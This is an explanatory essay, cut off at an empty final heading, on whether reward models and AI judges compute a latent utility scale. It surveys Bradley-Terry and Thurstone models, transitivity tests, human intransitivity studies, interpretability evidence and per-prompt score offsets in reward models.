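# Do Reward Models and AI Judges Compute a Latent Utility Scale?

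## What would it mean for a judge to have a utility scale?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write many things that nobody can mark simply right or wrong, such as summaries, advice and poems. Developers who want to improve or rank these systems have to tell better answers from worse ones far more often than they can afford to ask people, so they use other models for much of this work. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it on records of which answers people or other models preferred. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess answers.

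AI judges mostly work in one of two formats, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a sample prompt for each. To give a pointwise score, the judge sees a single answer and rates it from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. To make a pairwise judgment, it sees two answers and decides which is better.

A judge has a latent utility scale if all its comparisons follow, apart from noise, from one hidden number per answer. The usual kind of reward model gives each answer a number. If it scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C, so its preferences cannot be circular. This doesn't show that its numbers mean anything beyond their order, or that the preferences it learned from followed such a scale. An AI judge that reads two answers together could have circular preferences, because its verdict on A and B could depend on a feature that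 matters only when those two are compared, or on which came first in the prompt.

### From comparisons to training

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviews the three usual stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, developers fine-tune a language model on good examples. Second, the model writes pairs of answers, human labellers pick the better answer in each pair, and developers fit a reward model that tends to score the picked answers above the rejected ones. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. If an AI judge replaces the labellers, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A judge's output can also be used directly in the third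 stage. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems for open-ended tasks, lists a winner label, a preference probability and a win rate as the forms a judge's pairwise output can take.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the known result that the ideal model after the last stage of RLHF gives each answer its old probability times exp(r/β), up to a factor that depends only on the prompt, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives β times the log of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can train the language model directly on labelled pairs by raising this log-ratio for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Each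 answer still has a hidden number, but it now comes from the language model's own probabilities.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Both methods normally connect hidden numbers to observed choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. If answer A has score s_A and answer B has score s_B, then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

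If answers A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability sigmoid(1), or 0.73. B beats C at the same rate, and A beats C with probability sigmoid(2), or 0.88. The odds of A beating C, about 7.4 to 1, are the product of the odds for the other two pairs, about 2.7 to 1 each. Any two of the win rates therefore determine the third. If a judge chose A over B and B over C 73% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, no Bradley-Terry scores could produce those rates, even though its preferences don't form a cycle. Formal tests of transitivity distinguish such cases from cycles.

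Adding 10 to every score changes none of the win rates, but doubling every score changes them to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. So the zero point is arbitrary, but the size of the gaps between scores matters. In RLHF, the zero point can even differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal trained model.

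*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about the noise that yields the Bradley-Terry formula. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's value and always picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, they follow the Thurstone model of 1927, under which scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give preference rates of 0.84 for each one-point gap and 0.98 for the two-point gap.

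This account attributes the randomness to differences among people. A single AI judge's verdicts vary instead because of random sampling, prompt wording and answer order, and nothing guarantees that this variation behaves like noise around a fixed number. The same paper points out that other explanations of the randomness lead to the same formula, so the model could still fit an AI judge, but this needs to be tested.

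### Order and distance

Only the order of the numbers matters on an ordinal scale, while an interval scale also gives meaning to the sizes of the differences between them. Order is enough to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model only has to rank answers in the same order as the true reward, and they train ordinary classifiers to do this.

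Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. In the formula behind DPO, with β set to 1, a one-point gap in reward multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 2.7 relative to the starting model, and a two-point gap multiplies them by 7.4. Compressing the rewards without changing their order therefore changes the target of training. Training also averages rewards over many prompts, so a point has to be worth the same on every prompt.

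Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example of what goes wrong without a utility scale. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, and model B is slightly better on two others. B wins two comparisons to one, but if the medical fix is worth 100 and B's improvements are worth 0.2 each, A is far better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that relies only on ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred model.

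The usual reply is that Bradley-Terry recovers distances from frequencies, because a bigger gap in value should produce a more lopsided vote. One of Whitfill and Slocum's two objections is that training sets typically hold a single comparison per pair, so there is no frequency to measure. This is weaker than it looks, because different pairs of answers often have a lot in common, and a model may be able to estimate frequencies across similar pairs.

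A reward model scores answers from features of their text, as Sun and colleagues stress, so comparisons of similar answers can stand in for repeated votes on one pair. The other objection is harder to answer. Removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every vote, so the formula would give them equal weight. Vote frequencies measure how reliably people can tell two answers apart, which is different from how much the difference matters. Experiments are needed to determine what the gaps in a real reward model's scores track.

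### Four claims about one scale

To say that a judge "has" a utility scale can mean any of these:

1. Its choices look as if they came from one scale.
2. A score can be decoded from its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads.
3. Changing that internal signal changes the verdict.
4. The judge normally forms its verdict from that signal.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) distinguish the last three as decodability, causal influence and causal use. They write that their experiments on open-weight judges establish decodability and causal influence but do not settle causal use.

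If a judge's choices fit a utility scale, that is little evidence about how the judge makes them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) restates a result from decision theory that some set of numbers reproduces any preferences that cover every pair and contain no cycles, however those preferences were produced. For example, a lookup table could store one verdict for each pair, all consistent with some ranking. It would pass every behavioural test for a utility scale without containing a score for any answer.

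Researchers usually look for a score inside a model by training a linear probe, a simple linear predictor that takes the model's activations as input. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that it may be left over from earlier processing and that no later step uses it. On a benchmark where the more polished answer is the worse one, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on judges to predict human preferences. The probes agreed with people far more often than the same judges' verdicts did, so the verdicts were not closely following whatever the probes had found.

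Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether information that can be decoded from a model also influences a different kind of decision. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper and less after a settled one. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separated "paper" from "settled" scenarios, including scenarios they had held back. They then added this direction to the model's activations while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. Steering toward "settled" raised the average wager by 7 francs, while steering equally hard toward "paper" raised it by 12, and the median change was zero both times. This null result is not conclusive, because a closely related direction barely moved the model's answer even to a direct question about whether the outcome was settled. The direction may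 have captured the information poorly, and the model could still use that information in some other form.

Steering can show that a direction influences the output without showing that the model uses it, because the intervention can create a route to the output that the model does not ordinarily take. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen. Suppose one direction in the activations differs between two inputs but has no effect downstream (a "disconnected" direction), while another could change the output but has the same value on both inputs (a "dormant" direction). Copying the value along either direction from one input to the other leaves the output unchanged. Copying along the diagonal between them can change the output, because part of the difference in the disconnected direction is written into the dormant one. A researcher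 could then mistake the diagonal for a variable the model uses. The paper reports such a case in a real network, though other researchers dispute that interpretation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing such results with the effect of copying the entire internal state at the same place. This involves no learned direction, so it shows what the network itself passes on. For the sentiment of a film review in one small model, a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. They prove that, to first order, this can happen only if the rest of the state pushes the output back. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the network's own effect rather than to have a large one.

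Switching off a component can also mislead researchers about what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately stops the bird from singing, yet birds recover their song after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state what operation a component performs, then test predictions that distinguish their account from rival ones.

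If a judge has a real internal scale, ordinary differences in the signal between two answers should predict how lopsided the verdict is, and swapping in the value from a third answer should shift the verdict by about the amount the scale implies. The signal should also persist when the format changes, even though verdicts may conflict. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), one model rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, then answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar. The paper traces conflicts of this kind to late, format-specific parts of the network, downstream of a shared evaluation.

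### Whose preference?

Studies of "model preferences" cover at least three things. A judge may estimate quality, as when a prompt asks which answer is better. It may instead predict what a person would prefer. The judge prompt in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) asks which answer the human is more likely to choose, and *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) simulates one particular evaluator from examples of that person's past judgments. A model may also express its own preferences, over states of the world or over tasks. Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two states they would prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and found, among other things, that the models avoid tedium.

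Developers train reward models to predict which answers labellers pick, but then use the scores as a measure of how good an answer is. Mazeika and colleagues also caution against mistaking a reward model for a language model's own values.

Circular choices can be correct when a judge is predicting what most people prefer, but they would be a mistake when it is estimating quality. Suppose three people rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A judge that predicted the majority correctly every time would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

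A judge's score for one quality can also reflect another. *APM* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored how well answers suited a particular user. The judge gave a large model 16 to 30 percent higher marks than a small one from the same family, although neither model had any information about the user. The scores for fit therefore partly reflected general quality.

Some of the most complete evidence for an internal scale concerns models' own preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility to each task. A linear probe predicted the utilities of tasks it had not seen, with a correlation of 0.87. Steering along the probe's direction, up for one task and down for the other, moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. These results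 cover fit, decoding and influence in one model, and the researchers found the direction with a probe rather than training it to have a large effect.

This is still evidence about choosing tasks, which may not use the same signal as grading answers. The scale also changed with the role the model was playing. The probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones for the default assistant, but did the reverse under a prompt that set up an evil persona. Judge prompts assign roles too. The sample prompts in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, begin by telling the model that it is an expert evaluator. A scale found under one prompt may therefore belong to that role and not to the model as a whole.

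## How can choices be tested for a single underlying scale?

Researchers can test whether a judge's choices are consistent with a single scale without looking inside the judge. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is not enough, because it produces scores even from choices that no scores could explain. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors. If all pairs meet equally often, the model gives the players equal scores and a 50% chance of winning any game, even though the winner of every game is certain. If rock meets scissors more often than either meets paper, the model ranks rock first, although no player is better overall.

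A test for a single underlying scale needs a pattern of choices that scores on that scale could not produce. Preference cycles, where A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, are the obvious candidate, but noise can also produce them.

### Cycles from noise alone

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C, and judges each pair once. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The opposite cycle is just as likely, so about 13% of such triples are cyclic even though the judge has a perfect scale. A judge that tosses a coin for every pair produces cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

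The rate of circular choices depends on the answers as well as the judge. It rises to 21% when scores are half a point apart and falls below 0.5% when they are three points apart. The same judge will therefore look more circular on a benchmark full of near-ties than on one with easy pairs.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far a set of choices is from an ordering. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes someone who prefers the higher of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, the choices contain one cycle, but if it is preferring 0 to 101, they contain 100. In both cases, reversing a single choice would restore the ordering.

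With one judgment per pair, a noisy judge with a scale can look the same as a judge with fixed circular preferences on an eighth of the triples. Repeated judgments can distinguish the two, because fixed preferences produce the same cycles every time, while noise would repeat a given cycle only about 6% of the time. The repeats have to be independent. Researchers who study people put unrelated choices between repeats so that participants don't just give the answer they remember. Language models keep no memory between separate runs, but with random sampling switched off they give nearly the same answer each time, so repeats provide almost no information about noise.

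Repeated questions also make it possible to estimate the noise, which Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, does with a "true-and-error" model. In its simplest version, a person has a fixed preference on each pair and reports the opposite with probability e. Two answers to the same question then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. At that error rate, a person whose true preferences contain no cycles would still produce cycles in 9% of triples.

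That 9% is the prediction of a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the person had a consistent ordering and departed from it only through noise. Some studies have used coin-tossing as the null model and reported circular preferences only when cycles were more common than coin-tossing would make them. Regenwetter and his co-authors criticise this in a companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), because someone who chose entirely at random would count as consistent. The test also gets weaker as items are added, because coin-tossing then produces more cycles. With five items, 904 of the 1,024 possible sets of choices contain a cycle.

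### Tests on choice rates

From repeated judgments, researchers can calculate the rate at which each item beats each other item. The least demanding condition on these rates is weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. When every triple meets this condition, the items can be ranked so that the majority winner of each pair is higher, and any numbers in that order form an ordinal scale. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the majorities, so a rate of 51% counts the same as a rate of 99%.

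Rates of 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C pass this test. They fail strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the rate for A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. A single scale implies the strong condition if all comparisons are equally noisy. The gap between A and C on the scale is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap makes the higher option win more often.

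This argument applies to every model in which the rate is a fixed, increasing function of the difference in scores, whatever the exact shape of the noise, as Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) note in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. A clear failure therefore rules out all of these models, including Bradley-Terry. The paper also defines a moderate condition, which requires A to beat C at a rate no lower than the smaller of the other two rates. The example fails this condition too.

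With only three items, choices can pass by luck. Three rates picked at random between 0 and 1 would satisfy the weak condition three quarters of the time, the moderate condition half the time and the strong condition a quarter of the time. Tests on larger sets are more informative because every triple has to pass.

The product rule, which follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, is an even stricter test. Under this rule, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. If A beats B and B beats C at rates of 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3 each and multiply to 49 to 9, so A should beat C with probability 0.845. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give an equivalent form of the rule in which both directions of a cycle must be equally likely, as they were for the judge with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

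If the product rule holds for every triple, Bradley-Terry scores exist. We can construct them by giving any one item a score of zero and scoring every other item by its log-odds of beating that one. The product rule then implies that the log-odds of one item beating another equal the first item's score minus the second's.

An observed rate of 0.6 where the formula predicts 0.845 is strong evidence against the formula, given enough judgments. A small mismatch may only mean that the noise has a slightly different shape. If the noise were normal instead of logistic, the predicted rate would be 0.853, and distinguishing it from 0.845 would take more than ten thousand judgments of the pair. Hamilton and colleagues remark that models fitted with the two kinds of noise are usually very similar in practice.

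### When some items are noisier than others

The Thurstone model, the version with normal noise, draws a new value for each item around its mean at every comparison, and the item with the higher value wins. In the simplest form, all items have the same variance. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, fits this form to the choices of 303 students in Vienna, who compared every pair of six universities and said which one they would rather visit. London gets a score of 0.98, Paris 0.56 and Stockholm 0. These scores imply that students should choose London over Stockholm 84% of the time. With ties split evenly, they chose London 86% of the time.

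A more general form gives each item its own variance. This makes sense if, for example, a judge's evaluation of an ambiguous joke changes a lot from one reading to the next while its evaluation of a plain factual answer barely changes. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. A beats B almost every time, but C's value varies so widely that B beats it only 54% of the time and A only 58%. This badly violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to beat C almost every time too.

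The weak condition still holds, because with normal draws the item with the higher mean wins more than half the time. A judge that passes the weak test and fails the strong one may therefore have a single scale with uneven noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) test language models against the strong condition in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. To derive that condition, they assume that the noise has the same distribution for every item. But the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices allows a separate variance for each item, so a failure of the strong condition would not rule out that model.

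Uneven noise also weakens the link between win rates and distances. In the example, A is almost certain to beat B, which is one point below it, but has only a 58% chance of beating C, which is two points below. Inferring distances directly from these rates would wrongly place B much further below A than C is. Correcting this requires estimating each item's variance, which takes more data.

### Several orderings instead of one

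A judge could also have a clear ordering at every moment, but not always the same one. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an academic adviser whose student offers her two meeting places at a time. She teaches in three different buildings and picks the place nearest to where she teaches that day. As a result, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. This violates even weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking on any given day is consistent. Her daily rankings combine into a cycle, just as the rankings of three voters can produce circular majority preferences.

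Choices that come from such a mixture of orderings must meet the triangle condition, which is that the rates of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to at most 2. Any one ordering can satisfy at most two of these three preferences, so the average over orderings cannot exceed two either. Three rates of 0.65 meet the condition because they add up to 1.95, but three rates of 0.8 violate it because they add up to 2.4.

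Choice rates can fail this test even when every majority agrees with a single order. For example, if A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time, the majorities give the order A, B, C. But C beats A 30% of the time, so the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 2.1. No mixture of orderings can produce a sum above 2. The table applies the main conditions to the examples so far.

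| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Product rule | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| nearly 1 | 0.54 | 0.58 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

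*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* explains that a mixture of orderings is mathematically equivalent to a set of hidden values that can change in any way from one judgment to the next. Thurstone models are a special case, so they always meet the triangle condition. A judge that fails it lacks even this loose kind of scale. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because a loop in which each option is chosen over the next 65% of the time passes even though no fixed ordering fits it.

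Passing the test doesn't prove that the choices come from a mixture of orderings. Someone with a circular preference who gave the wrong answer a third of the time would have the same choice rates as the adviser. Counting cycles can also mislead. If the adviser's ordering were redrawn at random before every choice, a third of her triples would be cyclic, which is more than coin-tossing produces. If she made all three choices in each triple on the same day, using one ordering, no triples would be cyclic.

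The rates are identical in both cases, so it helps to record which judgments were made under the same conditions. Regenwetter and colleagues assume a fresh random draw at each choice. Birnbaum's comment, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), contrasts that assumption with a different approach.

For up to five items, a mixture of orderings can explain any rates that satisfy the triangle condition. For six or more, the rates must also satisfy other inequalities. The full list has 910 inequalities for six items and at least 488 million for eight. Computers can check whether particular rates fit without writing out the list.

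### Splitting choices into scores and cycles

Data either pass or fail the conditions above. HodgeRank, the method of *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), measures how much of the data a set of scores can explain. It splits the comparisons into a part that comes from differences in score and a part made up of cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Okahara and colleagues apply the same split to log-odds.

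When the data cover every pair and all pairs count equally, an item's score is its average log-odds against all the items, counting zero for itself. For example, if the rates are 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C, the log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41, and A, B and C score 0.42, 0 and −0.42. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part, which is 0.43 each for A over B, B over C and C over A.

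The sum of squares of the original log-odds equals the sum of squares of the score part plus that of the cyclic part, so each part accounts for a definite share of the total. In this example, the cyclic share is 35%. Scores cannot explain that share, even though the majority preferences follow the order A, B, C and contain no cycle.

The cyclic share still has to be compared with a null model. Ten items form 45 pairs, and scores can account for only nine independent dimensions of the data, which leaves 36 for cycles. Noise spread evenly over the pairs would therefore have a cyclic share of about 80%, and limited data will give even a perfect Bradley-Terry judge some cyclic share. A Thurstone judge will also have a small cyclic share on the log-odds scale, because its noise follows a different distribution.

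Missing comparisons complicate these tests. If researchers compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, they may find an inconsistency around the loop of four that they can't trace to any three items. HodgeRank puts this kind of inconsistency into a separate "harmonic" part, which disappears when the data include every pair. If two groups of items have no comparisons between them, their scores have no common zero point. For the same reason, Cattelan notes that comparisons from separate studies can be combined only if the studies share at least one item.

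### How consistent are people?

Human choices are the natural baseline for AI judges and supply much of the training data for reward models. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) gives the classic evidence that people can have circular preferences. It starts with an employer who follows a rule that seems sensible. The employer picks the more intelligent candidate, but if two candidates' IQ scores differ by three points or less, he treats the gap as unreliable and picks the more experienced one. If each candidate in a line is slightly brighter and less experienced than the one before, the employer will prefer the earlier candidate in every neighbouring pair but the later one when the two are far apart.

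Tversky built five gambles on this pattern. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He screened 18 students and kept the eight whose initial choices suggested the rule. Each of them judged every pair 20 times over five weeks. One participant chose the gamble with the larger prize in 75% to 85% of judgments on each neighbouring pair, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Another described the rule almost exactly, but when asked whether it might lead to circular choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

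Six of the eight participants had choice rates that violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test rejected the condition for five of them. But the test wrongly used a standard chi-squared distribution, which does not apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best-fitting rates lie on the edge of what the hypothesis allows. Regenwetter and colleagues report that only one violation remained significant after a correction published in 1985. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, use more accurate methods and find three significant violations.

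Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same data against a mixture of orderings. Six participants had rates outside the triangle condition, but only one was significantly outside it. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, which gave 54 sets of choices. Two of these broke the condition significantly, about as many as expected by chance, and both came from the same person. Another 23 satisfied it perfectly. The researchers then simulated 1,000 sets with underlying rates drawn at random from outside the condition, and none satisfied it perfectly.

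Counting cycles would not have singled out the same sets of choices. The two sets that significantly violated the mixture model contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of 200, but twelve sets that were consistent with a mixture contained more than 29, and six of those twelve fitted perfectly.

So gross violations were rare once the analysis allowed for variable choices. This is evidence that people usually choose from some consistent ordering, but not that each person has one fixed scale, because a mixture of such orderings can break weak stochastic transitivity, strong stochastic transitivity and the product rule. A lack of significant violations also doesn't show that the mixture is right. With 20 judgments per pair, the standard error of a rate can be as large as 0.11, so moderate violations are easy to miss.

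Bayesian methods, which compare a transitive model directly with an unconstrained one, have given results less favourable to transitivity. Earlier Bayesian analyses of four replications of Tversky's experiment, summarised by Ranyard and colleagues, found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants and against the triangle condition for about a quarter. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times and choice frequencies to separate preferences from noise in two datasets. They conclude that a substantial proportion of the violations reflect truly circular preferences, which no model with consistent preferences and noisy choices could explain.

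How often people choose in circles depends heavily on the options. Birnbaum had 220 people judge each choice four times and found only about 3% violations. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. They drew on a paradox that three lotteries can illustrate. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7, all with equal chances. All three have the same average, but the first pays more than the second five times in nine, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first. Anyone who picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more from each pair will therefore choose in a circle.

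The spacing of similar options affects whether a test finds circular preferences. When Tversky gave 36 new students three sets of gambles, 13 showed his circular pattern on the original set, but only six did when he widened the steps in probability between gambles. A test of an AI judge on arbitrary answers could likewise miss cycles that carefully chosen triples would reveal.

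## What do a reward model's scores measure?

The usual reward model gives each answer a single number, so it would pass every test of transitivity, whatever it had learned. If we convert the gaps between its scores into win rates with the Bradley-Terry formula, those rates satisfy even the product rule. Position bias can't arise either, because the model scores each answer separately. Sun and colleagues note that swapping the two answers just flips the prediction.

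A reward model therefore has a scale by design, but we still need to test whether the order of its scores tracks quality and whether the sizes of the gaps between them mean anything.

Other designs lack this guarantee, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares several. A pairwise reward model such as PairRM reads two answers together and scores the comparison. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its verdict as text, often after a written critique, and many of these also read two answers at once. Models that read two answers together can change their verdict when the order of the answers changes. They can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as an AI judge can. A generative model that rates each answer separately can't produce such a cycle from one set of ratings, but the ratings may change when it samples again, and whole-number ratings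 often tie. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) averaged ten such ratings per answer from each of two Claude models, and still found ties in 27% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt for one model and 36% for the other.

A reward model that reads one answer at a time can still produce cycles. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes a model that gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Training makes a rating drawn for the preferred answer likely to be higher than one drawn for the other. Three answers would beat one another in a cycle if their ratings were spread like the payouts in the lottery paradox behind Butler and Pogrebna's experiments. In use, the model avoids this because it scores each answer by its average rating, which would be the same for all three.

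### A free constant for every prompt

Developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model by minimising

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

over labelled pairs, where r is the score, x the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. A constant c(x) added to the score of every answer to prompt x cancels in the difference between the two scores, which is why the zero point can vary from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore can't determine what the constants should be.

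A model might score two answers to a medical question 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt 2 and 0. Adding 5 to both poems' scores leaves the loss unchanged but puts the worse poem above the better medical answer. This doesn't affect a choice between the poems, but it can change which answers remain when a dataset is filtered by keeping every answer above a fixed score.

Real reward models' scores vary more between prompts than human ratings do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran six models on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of answers with human ratings of helpfulness. Between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores lay between prompts, compared with almost none of the variation in human ratings. Free constants can't fully explain this, because three of the six models learned from ratings of single answers, and that kind of training penalises a wrong constant. Much of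 the difference between prompts remained when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, so some of it must come from the text of the answers.

These differences contain some information about which prompts have better answers, even in the three models whose pairwise training did not require it. In an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, human ratings do vary between prompts. The 30% of its answers that each model scored highest had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt, which changes no ranking within a prompt, and selected again. The average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The scores probably contain this information because one network scores the answers to every prompt, and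 features that mark a good answer to one prompt also raise the scores of answers to others.

The score levels still don't transfer reliably between datasets. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2, although some of the increase may be because HelpSteer2 has better answers.

Human ratings can supply information that comparisons leave out. The same researchers trained small models that differed only in whether the loss included each prompt's average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, including this average raised the mean rating of the answers selected by 0.12 points. The model trained without it was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so a benchmark that only compares answers within prompts would have scored the worse filter higher.

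In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort users' reactions to 186,000 chatbot answers in ordinary use into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They then trained a reward model to predict the level. Across prompts, it separated well-received from badly received answers better than several Bradley-Terry reward models. But it had an advantage, because the same labelling process produced both its training data and the test. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried it on HelpSteer, the answers it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models' averages.

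### When order is enough

The first assumption that Sun and colleagues identify behind the Bradley-Terry formula is that every answer has a fixed true value. This is the assumption of a latent utility scale, so fitting the formula assumes that the scale exists. Their assumption about noise is that differences between annotators' biases follow a logistic distribution. This can hold for all pairs at once if the biases are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve.

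Learning the order of answers requires weaker assumptions. Sun and colleagues assume only that annotators pick the truly better answer more reliably as the gap in value grows, whatever the exact shape of that relationship. They prove that a reward model that agrees with enough of these labels will probably agree with the true order too, but the guarantee requires more than 85% agreement. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, models trained on HelpSteer2 agreed with only about 75% of held-out labels, so the guarantee would not cover them.

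Sun and colleagues say that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order to be useful for picking the best of several answers and for contextual bandits, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which one choice doesn't affect the next. RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model also needs the gaps between scores to be right.

Their alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier that takes one answer, predicts whether it won or lost its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the score. This fixes the free constant, but not usefully, because every labelled pair contributes one winner and one loser, so the average target is one half on every prompt, however good the answers were. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model to output 1 for winners and 0 for losers, only 13% of the variation in its scores was between prompts, the lowest share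 of any model they trained at that size.

Comparing answers to different prompts would tie the constants to something more informative. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, and they prove that under fairly general conditions these would make labels more accurate, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in value. In their example, the share of correct labels rises from 67% to 84% when the variance of the values is ten times as large. All of this assumes that annotators can place a medical answer and a poem on one scale of value, which is part of what needs to be shown.

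### Do wider gaps mean surer preferences?

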